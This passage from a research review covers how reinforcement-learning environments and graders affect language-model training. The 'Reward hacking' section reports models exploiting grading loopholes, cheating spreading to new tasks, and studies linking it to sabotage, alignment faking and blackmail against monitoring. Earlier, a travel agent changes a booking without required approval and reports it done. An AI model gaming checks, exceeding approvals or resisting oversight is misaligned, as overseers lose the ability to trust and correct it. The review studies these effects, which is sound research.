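At a 2% pass rate, 85% of groups of 8 attempts contain no success and teach the model nothing, but most groups of 64 contain at least one. This is why one success in 64 can be enough for the interviewees. It shows that the task is possible, and a laboratory willing to use large groups can train on it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a similar argument for giving hard tasks more attempts, since most of them provide no training signal when groups are small and fixed in size.

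Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success, though. At a 2% pass rate, the model needs 50 attempts on average for each success, compared with two at 50%. Requiring one success in 64 attempts is also a noisy test for deciding which tasks to keep. A builder who relied on it would discard about 27% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%, compared with 8% if the test used 128 attempts.

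When a model solves a task 70% of the time, 94% of groups of 8 attempts still contain both successes and failures, so a lack of mixed groups doesn't explain why anyone would drop the task at that point. A more likely reason is that the model has less left to learn from it than from a harder task.

Some mixed groups are more useful for training than others. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that with a pass-or-fail grader, the average correction to the model has an upper limit proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The limit is highest at a 50% pass rate, and at 2% it is only 28% as high. The paper presents this as a simplified account of training, but also tests it.

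One study trained five models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on a pool of more than 3 million mathematics problems. A small separate model predicted which problems would produce the most varied scores, and training concentrated on those. Accuracy on held-out problems was 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO on the same hardware. Because the pool of problems stayed the same, this is good evidence that difficulty itself affects learning. However, an earlier method that selects problems near a target pass rate did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models, so it seems harder to find problems of the right difficulty than to know what that difficulty is.

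A simpler approach is to discard groups with identical scores, which teach nothing under GRPO, and try other tasks until there are enough mixed groups. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University did this in *DAPO* (2025), as the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. But in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of 8, filtering held back accuracy after about 75 training steps and used more compute.

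### Quality depends on the model

DAPO also reports that the share of tasks the model always solved kept growing during training. A task becomes less useful for training as the model learns to solve it, so the same task may be ideal for a 2025 model and useless for a 2026 one.

An environment's quality has no fixed value because it depends on the model that trains on it. A quality score would have to describe the two together, unlike a parameter count, which describes a model on its own.

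A fixed difficulty rating would not solve this problem. Jiaxin Zhang cites a result from SWE-smith, which creates coding tasks by breaking working programs. Its difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task, but not how useful the task was for training.

Developers can sometimes make a solved task useful again. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting the model partway through a failed attempt, so that success is uncertain. Changing the grader can also work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with a grader that rewarded speed as well as correctness. On easy problems, 51.3% of its attempts met one of the stricter speed standards, compared with 31.9% after training for correctness alone, and its attempts were correct slightly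 more often. The paper suggests that part of the gain came from problems that had become too easy when graded only for correctness.

At the other extreme, *POPE* (2026) finds that training stalls on problems the model never solves, even with larger batches or longer runs. These problems may become useful later if the model first improves on something else.

### Environments that adapt

Some researchers build environments that get harder as the model improves. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 of them, each a program that generates puzzles and checks the answers. The tasks include sorting a list of numbers, completing a Sudoku and finding an integral. Each environment starts at its easiest level. Once the model solves at least 90% of the puzzles at the hardest level in use, the program adds a harder level, and later it drops the easiest ones.

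To test whether this helps, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the sorting and multiplication environments, with either adaptive or fixed levels. With only the two easiest levels as the fixed set, the share of puzzles that gave mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With fixed levels from 0 to 100, learning continued, but few puzzles were suitably difficult and the model did worse than with adaptive levels.

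They then trained on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty level in use ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these but gave worse results. The right difficulty varies between environments as well as between models, and nobody could have set it correctly for all 256 in advance.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, automate more of the work. They used a language model to help turn programming problems into 2,739 environments, and checked the generated problems by running several known solutions and comparing their answers. During training, the software adjusts each environment's difficulty with the rule

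new d = d + β × (accuracy − target)

where d is the difficulty and β controls how fast it changes. Only 64 environments are active at a time. If an environment's difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, another takes its place. The retired environment goes back into the pool, because the model may be able to learn from it later.

A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 54.3% on five benchmarks after this training, compared with 52.0% and 51.1% after training on two fixed sets of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, one of the three mathematics tests, it scored slightly lower than after training on either fixed set. The tasks differed in content as well as in whether they adapted, so these comparisons can't show which difference caused the gain. Results fell when Xu and colleagues removed either the difficulty rule or the replacement of environments, which is better evidence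 that adapting helps.

Most of this work uses puzzles with exact answers. *SEAL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use software tools, with the agent and its environment changing together. Its average gains on tools absent from training were 2.2 to 4.3 times those of ordinary RL. But ordinary RL gained only about one point, and the experiment had one run per condition.

### Number, diversity, realism and price

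The sorting environment can generate unlimited puzzles, so the number of puzzles is almost useless as a measure of its quality. Longer lists make the puzzles harder but not more diverse. Xu and colleagues point out that all the problems from one environment share a few templates and ways to fail, so learning can level off once the model has learned to handle them.

Counting environments instead of puzzles requires deciding when two environments are different. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting two environments as one if they respond in the same way to everything a model might try, even if their code differs. Diversity can also conflict with the interviewees' wish for shared skills, since learning one task doesn't help with another if the two have nothing in common.

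The evidence for realism is harder to interpret. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer support organization with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records and other entities, built by Surge AI, a company that sells environments. After the model GLM 4.6 trained on it for one epoch, its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks by 4.5 to 7.4 points. The paper lists quality, diversity and realism as separate factors behind these gains. To isolate the effect of realism, Surge AI would have had to train the same model on a less realistic version with equally good tasks and graders.

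Price is further still from quality. Exclusive rights, for example, make an environment more expensive without changing what a model can learn from it.

A realistic environment can also teach the wrong thing if its grader is faulty. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes Microsoft's simulated travel support desk. In one task, a traveler asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval and told the traveler it was done. Microsoft's grader can catch this violation because it checks the records the agent leaves behind.

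Sound grading has to come before the other criteria, because a pass rate can't show whether a task is suitable if the grader passes incorrect behavior. If the grader checked only whether the traveler got the new room, the pass rate would be 75%, which looks like a reasonable difficulty. Training would then strengthen the model's habit of ignoring the policy, even though the simulation would be just as realistic. Microsoft used its own grader to train the model for 50 steps on other tasks. The model then left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, and the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107 on the full set of 507.

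By contrast, the puzzles in RLVE have exact grading but almost no realism. The model can't use tools or run programs, and few jobs involve tasks like sorting long lists by hand. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving, and trained it further on all 400 environments. About 1,100 GPU-hours on the puzzles raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with only 0.49 points from more than three times as much compute on the original problems.

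Part of that gain may have come from giving the model new problems, and the experiment used only one small model. Still, it shows that an environment can be useful without resembling any job. The benefit may not extend to other kinds of tasks. All six benchmarks test mathematics, coding or logic, and none tests whether a model can handle a refund or follow a company's approval policy. A laboratory could reasonably call these puzzles excellent for training a better mathematician, but it would have no evidence that they help train a better travel agent.

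## What grading errors do to training

The people Barber and Denain interviewed ranked sound grading as most important, but interviews can't show how much a faulty grader harms training. In 2026, several teams measured this by training copies of one model on the same tasks and changing only the grading accuracy. Because the number of tasks stays fixed, these experiments test quality separately from quantity.

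### False passes and false failures

A grader makes a false pass when it accepts a wrong attempt, and a false failure when it rejects a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two kinds of error in one index:

J = true-pass rate − false-pass rate

The true-pass rate is the share of correct attempts that pass, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong attempts that pass. J is the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that passes attempts at random has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader passes wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

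Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, and the grader passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct, and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 wrong attempts, 190 pass. Only 45 of the 235 rewarded attempts, or 19%, are correct.

Training on these rewards still moves the model in the right direction, because a correct attempt is much more likely to pass than a wrong one. In this example, GRPO gives a correct attempt an average advantage of about 1.6 and a wrong one about −0.1. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between these averages is J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here it is 1.65, compared with 4.6 for a perfect grader, so the training signal is about a third as strong. The problem shrinks as the model improves, and once it succeeds half the time, 82% of rewarded attempts are correct.

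Their theory predicts that random errors slow training without changing the final result, as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the model should learn nothing, and if J is negative, it should get worse. To test this, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the grader's scores. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

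| J | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The grader in the worked example, which has a J of 0.7, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that perfect grading did, even though most of its early rewards went to wrong programs. The two graders with a J of 0.3 gave different results, so J doesn't account for all the effects of grading errors, and false passes seem to do more harm than false failures. The direction of learning matched the theory in every case. But each run lasted only two passes through the problems, and the noisy runs were still behind at the end, so the experiment can't show whether more training would have closed the gap.

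Real graders fall well within the range where the theory predicts learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In one study, a program that checked answers to a set of mathematics problems against a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.9. A language model grading the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.5. If the errors were random, training with the language model as grader would still work but take about twice as long as with a perfect grader.

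### Two findings that seem to conflict

Researchers disagree about whether graders need to be accurate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, each with three tests. Each time the model made a group of attempts at a problem, the grader had a fixed chance of reversing every test result for the whole group. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, left the grader unchanged but gave it wrong answer keys. In mathematics, they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones that the model had produced. In a second experiment, models had to turn questions into database queries, and the wrong answers were mistakes people had made when writing the dataset.

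| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Zhu and Kang, database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters |
| Training tasks | 374 | 12,769 | 600 |
| Share with errors | 5 to 20% | 100% | 62% |
| Loss compared with clean training | Under 1 point | 8.5 to 10 points | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

The database experiment is especially useful because its errors occurred naturally. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from a widely used dataset and changed 372 of them, with one person proposing corrections and another checking them. They then trained each model once on the original set and once on the corrected one. Both sets contain the same 600 questions, so they are equal by task count.

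Zhu and Kang ran their mathematics experiment in response to earlier reports that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers used in one such study and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and the checking software missed correct answers that were written differently. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data. Training on the rest worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

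Memorized questions could also distort any result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the model, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, can often reproduce the rest, which suggests that its pretraining data included many of the test's problems. But Zhu and Kang found similar losses on competition problems, including some published after the model's last update, so memorization is unlikely to explain the losses.

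The evidence that training tolerates grading errors is less precise than the headline figure suggests. Plesner and colleagues tested on only 90 problems. At a 20% error rate, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They found a loss of about 2 points at 30% and a much larger one at 40%. All three researchers work for Handshake AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in how much accuracy its customers demand. Kang is affiliated with another company, Bridgewater AIA Labs, which sponsored the work on wrong answers.

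The results conflict much less when the error rates are similar. When 10% of the answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points in mathematics, which is within the uncertainty of the Python result. Their large losses came from data that was mostly or entirely wrong. The two teams also studied different kinds of error, and Gupta and Joshi consider this the main reason for the disagreement.

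### Random and systematic errors

The errors in the Python experiment were random, meaning they didn't depend on what the model wrote, and they were unusually harmless even for random errors. Reversing every score in a group reverses every advantage, so the group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% outweigh them, and the average push is still 60% as strong as with a perfect grader. The errors also changed each time the model returned to a problem, so no mistake was reinforced consistently.

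Reversing the scores of single attempts lowered test performance more. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best average test score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, although Plesner and colleagues ran this version only twice.

A systematic grading error depends on the content of the attempt, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it. For example, a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong keys matched answers the model already tended to give, so training strengthened its existing mistakes. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones.

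*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly by training two small models to add and subtract decimals, where the correct answer is always known. With a correct grader, the success rate rose from roughly 20% to 90%. Random errors delayed this improvement but barely changed the final rate.

Systematic false failures also mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer written in English. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

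Systematic false passes were worse. One grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly all wrong answers were passing, and the models stopped improving because almost every attempt got the same reward. Other graders accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but otherwise worked mostly as before. Its success rate levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and its success rate fell to 0.6%.

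The outcome depended on which habit accompanied the word in the model's answers. A model can open politely and still get the arithmetic right, but not if it makes up program output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases and found that training tended to collapse when a phrase was already common in the model's answers and usually appeared in the worse ones.

J measured before training can't predict these results because J changes during training. A grader that accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.95, so a buyer who measured it before training would rate it as nearly perfect. If the model then learns to produce the kind of wrong attempt that passes, the false-pass rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero.

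A grader with a lower error rate at the start of training can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues tightened the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. The stricter grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them towards consistently guessing too high or too low. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge environment quality in advance, since a grader's error rate is one of the few features a buyer could measure before training.

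Some systematic false passes are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for Python problems raised training scores by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The wrong programs that passed had no common feature that the model could learn to reproduce.

Language models used as graders may have flaws that are easier to learn. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1%, not far below the 90.0% it reached with clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This is what one would expect if the model had learned what the smaller judge wrongly accepts, though there was only one run with each judge and the two judges differ in more than accuracy.

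An accurate grader can be worth its cost even if a laboratory uses it only occasionally. In the arithmetic experiments, using the correct grader on one training step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grader errors in long agent tasks, the kind environment builders most want to sell.

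### Tasks that nobody can complete

Even a perfect grader doesn't help if the task is impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used a language model to generate 500 simulated websites, including shops, banks and clinics, with 6,842 tasks in total. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Links led nowhere, pages didn't match the site's records, and some forms lacked a submit button. People who tried the tasks succeeded 36.9% of the time.

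Software then found and repaired such faults in about 18 minutes per site. The share of feasible tasks rose to 94.8%, and people's success rate rose to 91.4%. Simpler checks, such as testing every link, raised the feasible share only to 53.2%, and people did worse than on the unrepaired sites.

To see which repairs mattered, the team left out one check at a time and trained an agent on each version.

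| Version of the websites | Feasible tasks | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| No limits on how actions change the site's records | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| No check that pages agree with each other | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| No check of the pages' content | 80.4% | 44.9% |
| No check that tasks are feasible | 75.6% | 38.5% |

Leaving out the feasibility check lowered the agent's success rate by 20 points, more than leaving out any other check in the table. Removing the limits on how actions could change the records left almost as many tasks feasible, but still lowered the success rate by more than 10 points. In that version, 14.3% of updates left the records in a state that broke the site's rules, so the agent was learning from a site that sometimes responded wrongly.

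The scoring rule also mattered. With all the checks in place but no partial credit for progress through a task, the agent succeeded only 42.6% of the time.

Barber and Denain's interviewees had complained about hastily generated website copies, and this experiment measures the harm. However, the agent had fewer than 10 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a small language model with 1 billion. A larger model might recognize a broken page and waste less effort on it, so the 20-point loss may not apply to larger models.

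### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning effectively searches for whatever the grader accepts, and this search produces reward hacking. If one attempt in a thousand passes because of a flaw in the grader, training makes that kind of attempt more likely, and a rare error can become the model's usual way of passing. Builders therefore can't dismiss a loophole just because models seldom use it at first.

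Models exploit flaws in grading during ordinary development as well as in experiments designed to produce this behavior. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found existing solutions left inside coding environments and used them to pass, until the developers removed the copies and protected the tests. The same behavior appeared on SWE-bench Verified. Such a flaw can therefore spoil the training and also inflate the score meant to show whether the training worked.

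A model that learns to cheat in some environments may do so in others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments with known loopholes. They then gave it new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that gpt-oss models trained on one set of exploits used other exploits more often, even without being asked, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

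Teaching a model beforehand not to cheat gave limited protection. Khursheed and colleagues first trained some copies to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. They kept some of the earlier lesson, since they cheated less than the ordinary model on short writing tasks unlike the ones in training.

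Cheating on tests may also lead to other kinds of misconduct, which would be more worrying. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack coding environments also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the general effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about possible shortcuts. They measured misconduct with conversations designed to provoke it and two invented workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system to monitor it.

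Misconduct increased as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Removing the loopholes from the training environment also avoided the problem, as did telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, even though it kept hacking. This suggests that the harm comes partly from what the model learns about its own behavior, not only from the false passes. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that such hacking was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model then spoke favorably of hacking when asked, but after RL it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents.

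Other teams have found weaker effects. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two models that had learned to hack showed some other misbehavior but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, only partly reproduced the effect and found no measurable benefit from telling models that hacking was acceptable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment that produced the hacking without the severe misconduct. The evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spreads to blackmail or sabotage. Whether it spreads that far seems to depend on the model and on how it learned to cheat.

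Repairing the environment is the most direct remedy, and it can be cheap. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, one project strengthened the graders for agents that use software tools and cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering the agents' success at the tasks. Another repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But a repair covers only the flaws that somebody has found. When researchers retrained a language-model judge to reject the tricks that had fooled it, a new search found other tricks that still worked 9% to 31% of the time.

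## What happens when environments are added

A laboratory can buy or build more environments as well as repair the ones it has. If environments now drive progress as parameters once did, adding more should improve a model in some regular way. Several teams have tested this by training copies of one model on larger and larger collections of environments.

### Separating environments, tasks and attempts

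The most detailed test is in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that a single count of training data combines three quantities that a laboratory can increase separately: the number of environments, the number of tasks in each environment, and the number of attempts the model makes at each task. In one comparison, two training runs of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, used the same number of tokens and FLOP but divided them differently among the three. Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

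He and colleagues count two environments as different only if they differ in their tools, the kinds of data they store, the effects of the model's actions or the way the grader connects to them. In the main experiments on mathematics and code, all the environments are versions of one Python tool. Some versions keep variables from one call to the next, and others cut off output after 200 characters.

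One experiment measured the effect of adding environments by training Qwen3-8B on between 8 and 256 of them. Each run had 10,240 tasks, about two million attempts and 1,000 training steps, so runs with more environments had fewer attempts in each one. Other experiments varied the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240 in the same way, and the number of attempts per task and environment from 1 to 32.

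The control is imperfect because the smallest runs must have repeated some pairings of a task with an environment. Each run that tested adding environments or tasks supposedly used 256,000 different pairings, but 8 environments and 10,240 tasks allow only 81,920.

### The fitted law

The results for each quantity followed a curve of the same kind as the pretraining laws:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so a model that always succeeds has a loss of 0 and one that succeeds 31% of the time has a loss of 1.17. L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. K sets the size of the part of the loss that D can reduce, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. Doubling D multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−α).

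In separate runs, the team varied model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and fitted the same curve. The table gives the four exponents and the effect of one doubling. The last column is an estimate that uses the constants in the paper's budget calculation and starts from an 8-billion-parameter model with 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 attempts.

| What doubles | α | Cut in its own part of the loss | Cut in the total loss |
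|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 0.086 |
| Model size | 0.30 | 19% | 0.086 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 0.008 |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% | 0.022 |

At this point, doubling the model size lowers the total loss as much as doubling the environments does. Environments have the steepest curve, but model size accounts for a larger part of the loss. The law is therefore no evidence that environments have made model size unimportant.

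Environments ranked ahead of tasks, and tasks ahead of attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject. Most used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, but the order was the same for Llama 3.1 and an older Qwen model. The exponents shifted by up to 0.05, and He et al. make a claim only about the order.

Other runs in the same paper are hard to reconcile with the law. Before the main experiments, the team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code to find out where adding more data stopped helping much. The model's success rate was 28.1% with 64 environments, 30.4% with 128, 31.2% with 256 and 31.5% with 512. Each further doubling cut the loss by about a third as much as the one before, whereas an exponent of 0.41 implies about three quarters as much. The paper also reports that, in the main experiments, the loss fell by at least 22% with each doubling from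 4 to 384 environments. At that rate, going from 128 to 256 environments would have raised success from 30.4% to about 40%.

These preliminary runs don't show the claimed order either. Quadrupling the environments to 256 added 3.1 points, and quadrupling the tasks to 10,240 added 3.0. Quadrupling the attempts to 8 added 5.2, though it also used more compute. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of results, so the order needs an independent check as much as the exponents do.

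### New worlds and new versions

An experiment with a fixed number of environments is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. He et al. call each separate repository, app or website a world, and can make many environments from one world by changing its tools or responses. They used 64 environments in every training run but varied the number of worlds these came from. The table gives the success rates.

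| Worlds × versions of each | Software repairs | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | not tested |

Every row has the same number of environments and the same compute, yet the best mix did almost 50% better than the worst on software repairs. A laboratory that reported only "64 environments" would leave out the mix, which caused this difference.

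The fitted exponent is 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for versions, so doubling the number of worlds helps about as much as tripling the number of versions of each. Changing only the content, such as the text of a problem or the starting data, gave an exponent of 0.07. These figures come from few worlds (at most 11 repositories, 8 apps and 4 websites), and the gains were already shrinking. Going from four worlds to eight added only 0.9 points on both software repairs and apps.

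The number of environments also limits how much adding tasks helps. With few environments, more tasks brought almost no improvement. A company that writes thousands of tasks for one simulated office may therefore see its results level off early.

The steepest curve does not always offer the best value, because costs differ. A generated environment cost $4.10 and a generated task $0.18. Since the exponents for new versions and new tasks are about the same, new tasks are better value than new versions when a laboratory has several worlds to work with. New worlds are the best value if they cost no more than about $40 each, but He and colleagues concede that a repository with working tests plausibly costs more.

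### The budget recipe

The paper then derives a rule for dividing a growing budget C. It recommends that environments grow as C^0.34, tasks as C^0.27, attempts as C^0.13 and model size as C^0.26. These exponents sum to one, as Chinchilla's did.

The recipe does not follow from the paper's equations. Chinchilla's exponents sum to one because training compute scales with the product of parameters and tokens. The paper's budget is instead a sum, with separate terms for environments, tasks, attempts and parameters. If the budget grows 32-fold, the recipe multiplies environments by 3.2, tasks and model size by 2.5, and attempts by 1.6. The total then rises at most 3.2-fold, which leaves about nine tenths of the budget unused.

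The correct exponents come from the condition for the best division, which is that the last dollar spent on each item must reduce the loss by the same amount. This gives

Dᵢ ∝ λ^(−1/(1 + αᵢ))

where Dᵢ is the amount of item i, αᵢ is its exponent in the law, and λ is the loss reduction that one more dollar would buy. As the budget grows, λ falls and every Dᵢ rises. The item with the smallest α rises fastest, because its returns fade most slowly, and in the end it takes up nearly the whole budget. Its amount then grows in proportion to C, and every other item grows as

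Dᵢ ∝ C^((1 + α_min)/(1 + αᵢ))

where α_min is the smallest exponent, 0.11 for attempts. The table compares the published recipe with this result, and with a numerical solution that uses the paper's own constants over the range of budgets it studied.

| | Published recipe | Very large budgets | Budgets in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
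| Attempts | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Model size | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 3.52 | 4.25 |

In both solutions, attempts grow fastest and environments slowest, which is the reverse of the published order for the three kinds of data. Environments still take the largest share of spending in the numerical solution, but their share falls from 61% at the smallest budget to 51% at the largest.

The paper's appendices don't remove the problem. One appendix adds a cost that is a product of model size and attempts, then allows for slow tools, failed attempts and idle chips. These additions change the published exponents by at most 0.06. Another repeats the calculation for four subjects, and the exponents again sum to 1.00 or 1.01.

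The team also tested the recipe by training a model, which provides evidence for it even if the derivation is unsound. Using results from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, they predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would succeed 51.7% of the time with 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts. The model averaged 51.3% over three runs. Putting nearly the whole budget into attempts gave 42.9%, and a split modelled on Chinchilla gave 47.3%.

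The chosen mix was clearly better than these two alternatives, but the run can't show that it was the best one. At the paper's own rates, the mix uses about 42 units, or 27 without the adjustment for synthetic data being less useful, while the budget was 32. The generator could produce only 384 different structures, so the other 116 environments reused a structure in a different world.

The result may be due more to model size than to environments. In the preliminary runs, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 31.5% with 512 environments and 31.2% with 32 attempts per task. The larger model scored about 20 points higher with similar amounts of data. If the two sets of runs used the same tests, most of that difference probably came from model size.

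### From zero to 2,000 environments

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used far more environments. The team, from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, used software agents to collect databases from the web and write tools for them, producing 1,978 environments with almost 20,000 tools. They then trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on four sets of tool-use tasks: database work, web search, requests that take several turns, and airline customer service.

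The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest gains between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500. Beyond 500 the score kept rising, but each addition helped less. Dong and colleagues suggest that the early environments supply important kinds of interaction the model had never practised, while later ones mostly make it more reliable.

Web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, accounts for half of the average gain. The starting scores match those of Qwen3-8B before any of this training, so the total gain includes the benefit of having any practice with tools. Before RL, the team also trained its models on 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model. The paper doesn't report whether runs with fewer environments had as many examples and tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of environments from that of the amount of training.

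Even so, training in environments took the small model slightly past one four times its size. Qwen3-32B, which did not have this training, averages 35.3% on the same four tests. The small model's lead comes mainly from web search, and Qwen3-32B is still ahead on database work and airline service.

Model size also helped when the training method was the same. The team's 14-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion-parameter model on all three of the paper's main test suites, by 3.6 to 4.4 points.

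### Fewer environments, better results

For *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built only 85 environments, covering areas such as travel, finance and office work. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on random sets of 50 and 75 environments and on all 85. Scores on tool-use requests that take several turns rose with each increase. Going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75, as one would expect from adding 10 environments instead of 25, though the paper presents the smaller gain as a sign of diminishing returns.

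The collection can also be compared with two larger ones, EnvScaler and AWM, whose developers released models trained on them. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | Environments | Tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

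Among the three collections, those with more environments did worse. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the collection with the most environments scored slightly lower than the untrained one.

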